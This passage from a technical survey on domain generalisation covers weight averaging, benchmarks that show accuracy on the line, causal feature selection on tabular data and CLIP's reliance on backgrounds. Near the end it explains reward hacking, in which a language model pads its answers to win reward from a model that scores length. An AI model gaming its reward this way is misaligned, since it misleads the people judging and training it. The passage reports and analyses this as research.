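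Cha and colleagues' method, SWAD, improves on ERM without training for invariance. It trains the network in the ordinary way but averages its weights over many training steps. The averaging starts when the loss on validation data stops falling and ends when that loss has clearly risen, which leaves out the steps where the network overfits.

The method is meant to find a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. If a new domain moves the best value of one weight by 0.1, the loss rises by 1 when it grows as 100 times the squared distance from the minimum, but by only 0.01 when it grows as the squared distance. Cha and colleagues found that ERM tends to stop at the edge of a flat region and that averaging moves the weights towards its centre.

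On the five real-image datasets, SWAD averaged 66.9%, compared with 63.3% for ERM in DomainBed. Part of this 3.6-point gain comes from the longer training on DomainNet. When Cha and colleagues retrained ERM in their own setup, it reached 64.2%, which reduces the gain to 2.7 points, still more than CORAL's 1.2-point lead over ERM in DomainBed. Combining CORAL with SWAD gave 67.3%, so feature matching added only 0.4 points to weight averaging.

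Cha and colleagues also give a theoretical bound on the loss in the new domain, but it can't explain these results. The bound is a sum, and one of its terms measures how much the training and test distributions differ. If the distributions don't overlap, as is nearly true of photographs and sketches, this term alone equals the largest possible loss, so the bound holds for any model.

In these experiments, higher accuracy in the training domains did not always come with higher accuracy in new ones. On PACS, CutMix, which pastes parts of one training image into another, raised accuracy in the training domains by 1.0 point but lowered it in the new domain by 1.5. SWAD improved both. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had suggested that ERM does well on new data largely because of techniques that improve accuracy on the training domains. CutMix is an exception to this explanation, though it may hold for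 larger networks.

### Stronger baselines and newer tests

Many of the scores above are more than five years old, but researchers still use them. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), for example, takes its PACS results for ERM, IRM, group DRO and CORAL from the 2021 DomainBed paper. Recent tables can therefore list a new method alongside baselines that nobody has retrained.

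Retraining can change the result considerably. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran ordinary training (ERM) and IB-ERM, which adds the information bottleneck from the sixth section. On the camera-trap images of Terra Incognita, the published scores were 46.1% for ERM and 56.4% for IB-ERM. In the new runs, ERM reached 49.0% and IB-ERM 50.3%, so IB-ERM's lead shrank from 10.3 points to 1.3. On OfficeHome, IB-ERM scored 1.5 points lower than ERM.

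ERM, or ordinary training, has also improved. *ERM++* (2023) tunes it more thoroughly and reports a 15% improvement over ERM with vision transformers, a newer type of image network. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites ERM++'s claim to outperform all recent methods on DomainBed. It also calls the effectiveness of training on pooled data a persistent puzzle.

Pretraining may be part of the answer. Yu and colleagues compared two ways of adapting a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet images. On OfficeHome, training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy and training the whole network gave 65.5%, so the ImageNet features worked better on the new domain than those learned from the training domains. But on the sketches in PACS, which look unlike ImageNet photographs, training only the last layer gave 45.9% and training the whole network gave 77.1%.

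A good score on OfficeHome may therefore reflect how well a method preserves what the network learned from ImageNet rather than how well it generalises from the training domains. Yu and colleagues recommend pretraining without labels or training from scratch. After pretraining with one label-free method, training the whole network on OfficeHome reached only 57.3%, but this was 14 points better than training only the last layer. When they retested ten domain generalisation methods under their revised rules, the ranking changed.

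Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, though. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) trained networks from random starting weights to recognise activities from a phone's motion sensors, and tuned them using only data from the training domains. In one of its two test settings, no alternative training objective significantly beat ERM and several were significantly worse. In the other, none differed significantly from ERM. ERM++, the strongest alternative, scored an average of 0.8 points above ERM in the first setting, a difference that could be due to chance.

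*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* proves that pooled training is not the best choice under posterior drift, where the same input can have different labels in different domains. For example, one customer might give four stars with the same words that another uses for five. A single rule for everyone has to compromise, and a model that uses information about the domain can do better. This approach is the opposite of invariance, and it requires such information about the new domain at prediction time.

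### Reported gains in medicine and chemistry

The best evidence for invariance training on real data comes from medicine, but the results conflict. Wiles and colleagues found that domain-adversarial training and augmentation worked best on an unseen hospital in Camelyon17. The calibration penalty from the fourth section also raised accuracy on this dataset. But in WILDS, CORAL scored 11 points below ERM on the same dataset, even though it matches features across hospitals, as domain-adversarial training does. Results vary so much between runs that it is hard to tell whether the methods or the random starting points explain these differences.

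One reason to expect gains on Camelyon17 is that hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and these differences have little to do with whether a cell is cancerous. A representation can therefore drop information about the hospital, including its staining, and still keep the information needed to detect tumours. This argument depends on the hospitals having similar proportions of tumour images. If the proportions differ, matching the features across hospitals causes the label shift problems described in the fourth section.

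The evidence on molecules is also mixed. The graph method at the end of the previous section had reported gains on most of its benchmarks, though its invariance measure did not account for all of those gains. On OGB-MolPCBA, which has more than 400,000 molecules and about 120,000 core structures, CORAL, IRM and group DRO all did worse than ERM. Each core structure is a separate environment with fewer than four molecules on average, which is too few to estimate how a feature relates to activity within that environment.

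## Do the benchmarks contain the shifts that invariance is meant for?

ERM's good scores may be due to the test data rather than to a weakness in the invariance methods. Ignoring a spurious feature improves accuracy only where that feature no longer predicts the label well. If the cows in a new country also stand mostly in pasture, a classifier trained with ERM that uses the background will score higher there than one that has successfully learned to ignore it.

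The Gaussian model from the sixth section shows how much a correlation has to change before ignoring it pays. For a label $y$ of 1 or −1, let the invariant feature $z_c$ have mean $y$ everywhere and the spurious feature $z_e$ have mean $\theta y$, with $\theta = 1$ in training and both variances equal to 1. A classifier that predicts the sign of $z_c + b\,z_e$ has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + b\,\theta}{\sqrt{1 + b^2}}\right),$$

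where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With unlimited data, ERM learns $b = 1$. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Weight $b$ on the spurious feature | Training, $\theta = 1$ | Test, $\theta = 0.8$ | Test, $\theta = 0.4$ | Test, $\theta = 0$ | Test, $\theta = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (invariant) | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
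| 0.5 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 81.4 | 67.3 |
| 1 (ERM) | 92.1 | 89.8 | 83.9 | 76.0 | 50.0 |

ERM's classifier outperforms the invariant one until $\theta$ falls below about 0.41, less than half its training value. At $\theta = 0$, where the spurious feature is uninformative but the correlation has not reversed, ERM is already eight points behind.

### Accuracy on the line

At $\theta = 0.8$, the classifiers have the same ranking as in training. Miller and colleagues (2021) found that real models mostly behave like this, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, restate the definition. For some slope $a$ and small $\epsilon$, every model $f$ satisfies

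$$\left|\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big) - a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)\big)\right| \le \epsilon.$$

$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}$ is accuracy on held-out data from the training environments ("in distribution"), and $\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}$ is accuracy in the new environment. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, which stretches out differences near 100%. Models with higher $\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}$ have higher $\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}$ if $a$ is positive and lower $\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}$ if $a$ is negative.

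Many researchers took the upward slope as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. On Colored MNIST, the slope is downward, because networks that rely on colour do better in training than those that rely on shape, but worse in the test environment.

A less reassuring explanation for the upward slope is that the shifts in the benchmarks are mild. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney et al., 2022) describes an earlier argument by Mania and Sra that the line appears when each example is about as likely in the new data as in the old, and a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong. Both conditions describe mild shifts. Colored MNIST violates both, since images whose colour disagrees with the label go from 15% of the data to 90%, and the shape network gets most of them right. Teney and colleagues also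 found that some real datasets do not show the upward line once the set of models is diverse enough.

Checking for the line normally takes labelled data from the new environment. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a substitute that needs only unlabelled data and measures how often pairs of networks give the same answer. Where agreement follows a line, the method estimates the error on new data to within 2% on average. Someone with unlabelled images from a new hospital could use this to judge whether to choose a model by its accuracy at the old hospitals.

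### What a valid test requires

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, call a benchmark misspecified if its test data does not include the shifts in spurious correlations that it is supposed to test for. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes such a condition in words. Between training and test, the non-causal correlations must reverse or their signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. In the table above, the columns for $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = -1$ meet this condition, but the column for $\theta = 0.8$ doesn't.

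Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading datasets, including image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most fail because they still show accuracy on the line. To find better ones, they suggest looking for natural interventions, which are outside events, such as a pandemic, that change the correlations. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the work, gives a medical example. In one collection of chest X-rays, many pictures of a collapsed lung also show the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A model that looks for the tube would miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. A test set in which most collapsed lungs already have a tube would not reveal the problem.

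A benchmark can contain a reversed correlation and still be easy if the training data contains one too. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows this on Colored MNIST, with the relation between colour and label reversed in one domain. The baseline methods did badly in that domain and well in the others. Adding another domain with the usual relation left the gap, but adding a second reversed domain almost closed it.

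Accuracy on the line, a strong positive correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, shows that a benchmark is a poor test of robustness to spurious features. A benchmark without it isn't necessarily a good test, because noisy labels can also weaken the correlation. Whether a benchmark is misspecified also depends on its purpose. If models show accuracy on the line at every new camera-trap location, an ecologist who wants to classify pictures from the next location should train with ERM.

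Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark built around spurious correlations do poorly on another, and that some of these benchmarks do not measure performance meaningfully. They advise practitioners to choose a method using the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

### Failures that the average hides

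Accuracy on the line can hold for a whole test set but fail for a large part of it. Suppose a shortcut still works on 80% of the test images but gives the wrong answer on the other 20%. One model is right on 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, which makes 76% overall. Another model relies more on the shortcut and scores 90% and 40%, which raises overall accuracy to 80% even though accuracy on the second group is 20 points lower.

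Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues built a method, OODSelect, to look for such groups. They first train hundreds or thousands of varied networks on the same data and record which test examples each one gets right. They then give every test example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

$$\operatorname{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\,\big(S - \lVert s \rVert_1\big)^2,$$

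where $s$ is the vector of weights, $\text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}$ is accuracy on the weighted examples and $S$ is the size of subset they want. The accuracies go through $\Phi^{-1}$ first. The networks that select the subset are different from those that test it, so the result does not depend on the quirks of one set of networks. The table gives the largest subset for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

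| Dataset | Test examples | Largest such subset | Share of test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

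On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the test data and −0.60 on the subset. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. On Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 pictures. That subset includes infrared pictures and pictures of partly hidden bobcats. The excluded pictures look more like the training data, with the bobcat in the centre and in daylight.

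A search for a negative correlation is likely to find some examples that produce one, so the controls matter. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, which suggests that difficulty alone does not explain the result. But wrong labels may be the cause in some cases. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. Hospitals that label the same finding differently would have a similar effect on many more images. The negative correlation therefore shows that better models fail on these examples, but not that a spurious feature is the reason. Salaudeen and colleagues are more cautious in the published paper, which says that the overall positive correlation "can be" an artefact of averaging, where the preprint has "often".

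### New inputs or changed correlations

Ye and colleagues, whose distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift appeared in the first section, also measure how much of each a dataset contains. Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions of the features $z$ that do not determine the label. Let $\mathcal{S}$ contain the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal{T}$ the values that occur in both. The two shifts are

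$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac12\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac12\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y \big|p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)\big|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. In Colored MNIST, red and green are equally common in training and test, so colour has no diversity shift. The probability that a red image has label 1 falls from 85% to 10%, and the probability for green images changes by the same amount, which gives a correlation shift of 0.75. In PACS, the style of the test pictures never occurs in training, so style has a diversity shift of 1 and no correlation shift.

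$z$ is unknown for real images, so Ye and colleagues estimate it. They train a network to predict from an image and its label whether the example comes from the training or the test environment. To do this well, the network must learn features that differ between the two environments in their frequency or their relation to the label. Ye and colleagues then estimate how these features are distributed in each environment and compute the two integrals.

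Most datasets turned out to have mainly one kind of shift. In PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17, it is diversity shift. In Colored MNIST, a modified set of celebrity photographs and NICO, which shows objects in varying contexts, it is correlation shift. The real-image datasets in DomainBed that Ye and colleagues tested therefore mostly contain new kinds of input, whereas IRM was introduced with an example in which a correlation reverses. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), measurements released with the newer benchmark NICO++ showed that earlier datasets cover only a narrow range of shift.

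The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of some of the sixteen methods that Ye and colleagues ran on the datasets with diversity shift. RSC makes a network learn without the features it currently relies on most.

| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | 82.8 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 94.9 | 71.1 |
| ERM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 94.7 | 70.5 |
| IRM | 81.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 95.0 | 70.3 |
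| V-REx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 94.1 | 70.0 |
| CORAL | 81.6 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.2 | 69.5 |
| Group DRO | 80.4 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 95.2 | 68.9 |

RSC is the only one of the sixteen methods with a higher average than ERM. Ye and colleagues also score each method by the number of datasets on which it clearly beats ERM minus the number on which it clearly loses. RSC, MMD (a feature-matching method) and SagNet (which aims to ignore style) have positive scores, while IRM and V-REx have slightly negative ones.

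Most methods beat ERM on at most one of the two groups of datasets. This suggests that a method's rank depends on the kind of shift in the test, which supports the defence of invariance methods. But on Colored MNIST and the celebrity photographs, Ye and colleagues chose models using data from the test domain, which a real user wouldn't have.

A dataset's position on these two scales is also only an average. Terra Incognita is classed as diversity shift, but better models do worse on a subset containing a quarter of its test images.

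### Causal features on tabular data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea behind invariance without relying on any particular algorithm. They used tabular data about people, whose columns have known meanings, so a researcher can pick out the causes by hand. If causal relations are more stable than others, a model that uses only the causal columns should do better in a new domain.

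They collected 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task they consulted existing research and sorted the features into overlapping groups. In the diabetes task, which has 25 features and divides people into domains by race, the groups were as follows:

- Four features counted as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status.
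- A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features added those where the influence may run both ways, such as weight, diet and exercise.
- Six features counted as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes affects them. High blood pressure and heart disease are examples.

Nastl and Hardt then trained a range of models, from tree ensembles to neural networks, on each group, with 50 tuning trials per method. They chose settings using only data from the training domains. The main results come from 42,000 models.

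In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the best accuracy in both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and those that used only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common label. Accuracy also fell significantly more between domains for the causal models than for the models with all features in seven tasks. It fell less for the causal models only in predicting hospital deaths, because there they always predicted the most common label.

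The most surprising result was that adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. Used alone, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

Eight tasks had enough training domains for IRM, V-REx and similar methods. None of these methods did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt also report results on six tasks for invariant causal prediction, the search over sets of variables described in the second section. It identified causes in only one of the six.

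Nastl and Hardt conclude that data of this kind rarely meets the theory's assumptions, and that those who favour causal methods should produce real datasets on which the methods succeed. They do not claim that the theory is wrong. They also offer an explanation for ERM's success. If every domain contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same features have the same chance of each label, then the best classifier in one domain is the best in all of them. This is covariate shift, under which discarding features can only lose information.

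### Unstable causes, mild shifts and the worst case

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many of the features Nastl and Hardt classed as causal were not stable. They looked at three tasks in which the causal features had done especially badly, and found that the relation to the label changed most for some of these features. In predicting income, for example, the relation of place of birth and race to income changed a great deal between domains, while for many features outside the causal group it hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues infer that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some features or lacked data on other causes of the label.

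Misclassifying a single feature would not explain the result. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added other features one at a time, and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost none of these sets beat the full set of features. The only exceptions were in the task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, and they all left out the feature that records which skill the question tests. That feature is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

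A stronger objection is that the data may lack some direct causes, and the theory guarantees stability only when the model has all of them. But surveys and hospital records seldom contain every direct cause, so the theory may still hold, but the method is no more useful. The objection also doesn't explain the results for IRM and V-REx, which search for stable relations and don't need anyone to list the causes.

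The size of the shift may matter more. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate this with

$$y = a\,x + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r} + \mathcal{N}(0, 1),$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ holds the other features, and $s$ is 1 in training. If all the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a regression on $x$ alone has a mean squared error of $1 + s^2\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2$ in a new domain. A regression on everything has $1 + (1-s)^2\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2$. Using everything is better for any $s$ above one half, and at $s = -1$ its excess error is four times as large. Machlanski and colleagues tested only $s = 1$ and $s = -1$, and each approach won the case that favours it. The example says little about causation as such, since $\mathbf{r}$ appears in the equation for $y$ just as $x$ does. Nastl and Hardt's own simulations agree that causal features do best only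 after a strong shift.

Another reply is that, in theory, a causal predictor is guaranteed to have the lowest worst-case error over a large class of environments, but not the lowest error in any particular one. Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy in the new domains that their datasets happen to contain, and these may be far from the worst case. That is fair, but no finite number of test domains could refute a claim about the worst conceivable one. The defence is testable only if its proponents name a realistic setting where a large shift occurs. Nastl and Hardt mention two candidates from earlier research, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

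### Telling a wrong benchmark from a wrong method

A reference model that has no access to the spurious feature can help show whether an invariance method scores poorly because of the dataset or because of the method. If the reference model clearly beats ERM in the test environment, the benchmark contains the right kind of shift. The feature's relation to the label must also differ between the training environments, or an invariance method cannot detect that the feature is spurious. When both conditions hold and an invariance method tuned without test labels comes close to the reference model, its poor scores on other datasets are probably due to those datasets. If it stays close to ERM, the problem is the method or how people tune it.

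Colored MNIST meets both requirements, with the greyscale network as the reference model. IRM still did no better than ERM in the reversed environment when models were chosen on the training domains, so the benchmark does not explain the failure. In the published version of DomainBed, choosing models on test data raised IRM's accuracy in that environment from about 10% to 58.5%. The IRM objective can therefore produce a much better model, but the usual selection rule fails to pick it.

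The subsets from OODSelect suggest which kinds of photographs contain the shifts that invariance is meant for. Testing on these subsets directly would be unfair, because they were chosen for the errors of ordinary networks and so favour any network that makes different errors. A researcher could instead describe a subset in words, such as infrared pictures of partly hidden animals, and collect new pictures that fit the description.

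For tabular data, the 500 random feature sets per task come close to a search for a reference model. If dropping some unstable feature had improved accuracy in the new domain, some of these sets would probably have shown it, at least in the tasks with few features. The two largest tasks have 7,491 features, far too many for 500 random sets to cover. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the search found no convincing case. Those 15 tasks can't show whether IRM would work on a shift it is meant for, but they suggest that such shifts are uncommon in data of this kind. The exception is the student task, where a method that learned from the training domains to ignore the skill feature would have had an advantage.

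## Does invariance training still matter for large pretrained models?

Most of the networks compared in the ninth section were pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Many researchers now start from CLIP or a similar model, pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images. A collection that large includes sketches, cartoons and cows on beaches, so pretraining may already have covered a domain that is missing from the data used to train the classifier. Invariance methods were designed to work with data from only a few environments, and they may add little if pretraining supplies data from thousands.

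CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Training moves each image's output towards the output for its caption and away from the outputs for other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training examples from the task.

Benchmark scores support the case for pretraining. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) tested an open version of CLIP on the five DomainBed datasets that don't use MNIST digits. Zero-shot, the model averaged 71.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) on the training domains lowered the average to 65.5%, and fine-tuning with CORAL lowered it to 65.0%. The best single method, CLIPood, reached 78.1%, partly by averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

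### Removing the test styles from the training data

A high score on sketches may mean that CLIP generalises to new styles, or only that it saw many sketches in training. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) separated these explanations by removing sketches from the training data. They labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a web collection used to train CLIP models, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Renditions are pictures with simplified or flat textures, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. Classifiers trained on these labels then sorted about 200 million images. Keeping only the high-confidence classifications left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

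An earlier attempt had removed only near-duplicates of the test images. At least 6.4% of the remaining images, or more than 11 million, were still renditions according to the new classifiers.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images and tested it on benchmarks they had cleaned in the same way. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
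|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions falls by more than half, while accuracy on natural images hardly changes. The drop was about as large with 4 million training images as with 57 million, which suggests that more photographs alone would not close the gap. All these models used the same fairly small network, though, so applying this result to much larger ones is conjecture. The 17.8% may also be slightly too high. About 95% of the held-out web images that the classifier labelled natural were natural, so up to 3 million of the "natural" images may be something else.

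Natural images did help somewhat. Models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions in the training set to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that domain generalisation remains unsolved even for very large datasets. This hardly matters for classifying sketches, because the web is full of them and CLIP has learned from them. It matters for data that the web lacks, such as images from a hospital's new scanner. The experiment also gives no reason to think that an invariance penalty would do better, because the penalty works by comparing domains and the natural images count as only one.

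### Images that pretraining covered badly

Teterwak and colleagues kept CLIP's training data as it was and divided the test data instead. For each test image $x$ with true label $t$, they measured how well the untouched CLIP model already matched the two:

$$\text{score}(x, t) = \frac{\langle f_I(x),\, f_T(t)\rangle}{\lVert f_I(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(t)\rVert},$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the image and text networks. They dropped images with scores below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. They split the rest at 0.21. The score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data did. Having seen a similar picture evidently helps less than having learned what it shows.

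| Method | All images | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| Trained on the test domain too | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

MIRO keeps the network's features close to CLIP's original ones. The best method is within about 6 points of a model that also trained on the test domain when images are well matched, but almost 19 points behind when they are poorly matched. On poorly matched camera-trap images from Terra Incognita, the best result was 24.9%, compared with 83.2% with training on the test location.

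A low score partly reflects difficulty, since the animal or object is often small in these pictures. But the model trained on the test domain loses 15 points between the two groups, while CLIPood loses 28. Difficulty may therefore account for about half of CLIPood's loss, and the rest looks like a failure to learn features that pretraining had not supplied.

CORAL, the only invariance method in this comparison, scored half a point below ERM over all images. Teterwak and colleagues did not test IRM. They used the settings each method's inventors recommended, so nobody had tuned CORAL for CLIP.

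### Backgrounds in CLIP

Web data may also contain the spurious correlation itself. If most polar bears on the web stand on snow, more web images will not teach a model to ignore snow. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal to look for such associations. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The final test set covers 45 kinds of animal, with a total of 7,174 photographs on each animal's easiest background and 5,926 on its hardest. For polar bears, the model's accuracy fell from 97.6% on snow to 70.9% on grass.

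The first row of the table is the model that selected the photographs. B, L and bigG stand for increasingly large networks.

| Model | Training data | Easy backgrounds (%) | Hard backgrounds (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | LAION, 400 million | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
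| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion, filtered | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| Supervised, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |

Larger networks and more carefully filtered data reduced the drop a good deal, but five times as much data from the same source barely reduced it. Wang and colleagues also prove, for a linear model with one invariant and one spurious feature, that training with CLIP's objective can lead the model to match captions with the background. When they fine-tuned CLIP on objects with coloured backgrounds, using its own objective made it no more robust than ordinary supervised training did, even when the captions named the colour.

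The ImageNet model has a smaller drop than the CLIP models with the same network, but this comparison favours it. Wang and colleagues chose photographs that a CLIP model did poorly on, in order to find associations specific to CLIP, and related models tend to make similar mistakes.

It is also doubtful that the background causes most of the drop. Vultures pictured against the sky are usually flying, while those in trees are usually sitting, so the two groups differ in pose as well as background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) replaced the backgrounds with grey and cropped the pictures to the animal, but a gap remained. *Concept Regions Matter* attributes the errors mainly to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar species. In *From What to How* (2025), CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers were, but less robust to ambiguous words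 such as "crane" and to writing inside images. Larger versions of CLIP again did better.

If a pretrained model still relies on backgrounds, that reliance can be reduced without an invariance penalty. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits the weights in CLIP's last four layers into 4,096 components and uses a language model to rate how strongly each one relates to backgrounds or locations. It then sets the components with high ratings to zero. Like last-layer retraining, this requires knowing in advance that the background is the problem.

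### Reward models that score the wrong thing

Language models raise the same problem in a different form. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to a prompt, and a reward model $r$ learns to predict which one they prefer:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The language model then trains to produce answers with high rewards. If people usually preferred the longer answer, perhaps because it was more complete, the reward model may learn to score length. The language model can then raise its reward by padding its answers, a form of reward hacking.

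When a language model is trained against a reward model, the training creates the distribution shift. Length may have predicted quality in the original comparisons, but it no longer does once the language model has learned to produce long answers regardless of quality. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) links reward hacking to causal misidentification, where a model is accurate on its training distribution but has learned the wrong causes. It adds that averaging several reward models reduces the problem without removing it.

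IRM's condition would apply directly to reward models. If two groups of annotators compare answers, then among pairs with the same difference in predicted reward, the first answer should win equally often in both groups. A reward model that scores only length fails this test if the longer answer wins 60% of the time in one group and 75% in the other. It passes if both groups favour length equally, just as an image's background passes when it is equally predictive in two countries.

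### Equal returns across groups of prompts

Zheng, Shen and colleagues applied an invariance penalty to the language model instead of the reward model. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) adapts V-REx, which penalises differences in risk between environments. With $\bar R$ for the average return, or total reward, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the average returns in two groups of data, the language model is trained to maximise

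$$\bar R - \beta \operatorname{Var}(R_1, R_2).$$

A small classifier assigns each answer to a group without using any group labels. It chooses the groups to maximise the variance, much as EIIL looks for the split that most violates invariance. This step alternates with training the language model, so the groups change as the model does. In practice, one group contains prompts on which the reward rises quickly and the other contains harder ones. The method also makes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model weaker on the hard group.

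The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and compared the method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, run with a fixed drift penalty. GPT-4 judged the answers. On prompts that invite harmful answers, the method won 40.4% of comparisons and lost 25.9%. On requests for help it won 29.5% and lost 6.7%, and on summaries it won 34.1% and lost 17.7%. Human judges gave similar results. Without the variance penalty, the method won 31.1% and lost 30.1% on harmful prompts, so most of its lead there came from the penalty. It tied on harmful prompts with DPO, a simpler method that needs no separate reward model.

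These gains do not show that the language model stopped exploiting a spurious feature. If the reward model favours length on easy and hard prompts alike, padding raises both returns without increasing the penalty. The penalty can also cause the objective to rise when performance falls. With returns of 8 and 4 and $\beta = 0.5$, the objective is $6 - 2 = 4$. Lowering the better return to 6 raises the objective to $5 - 0.5 = 4.5$, although no prompt has a better answer.

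### Rewards that ignore a named feature

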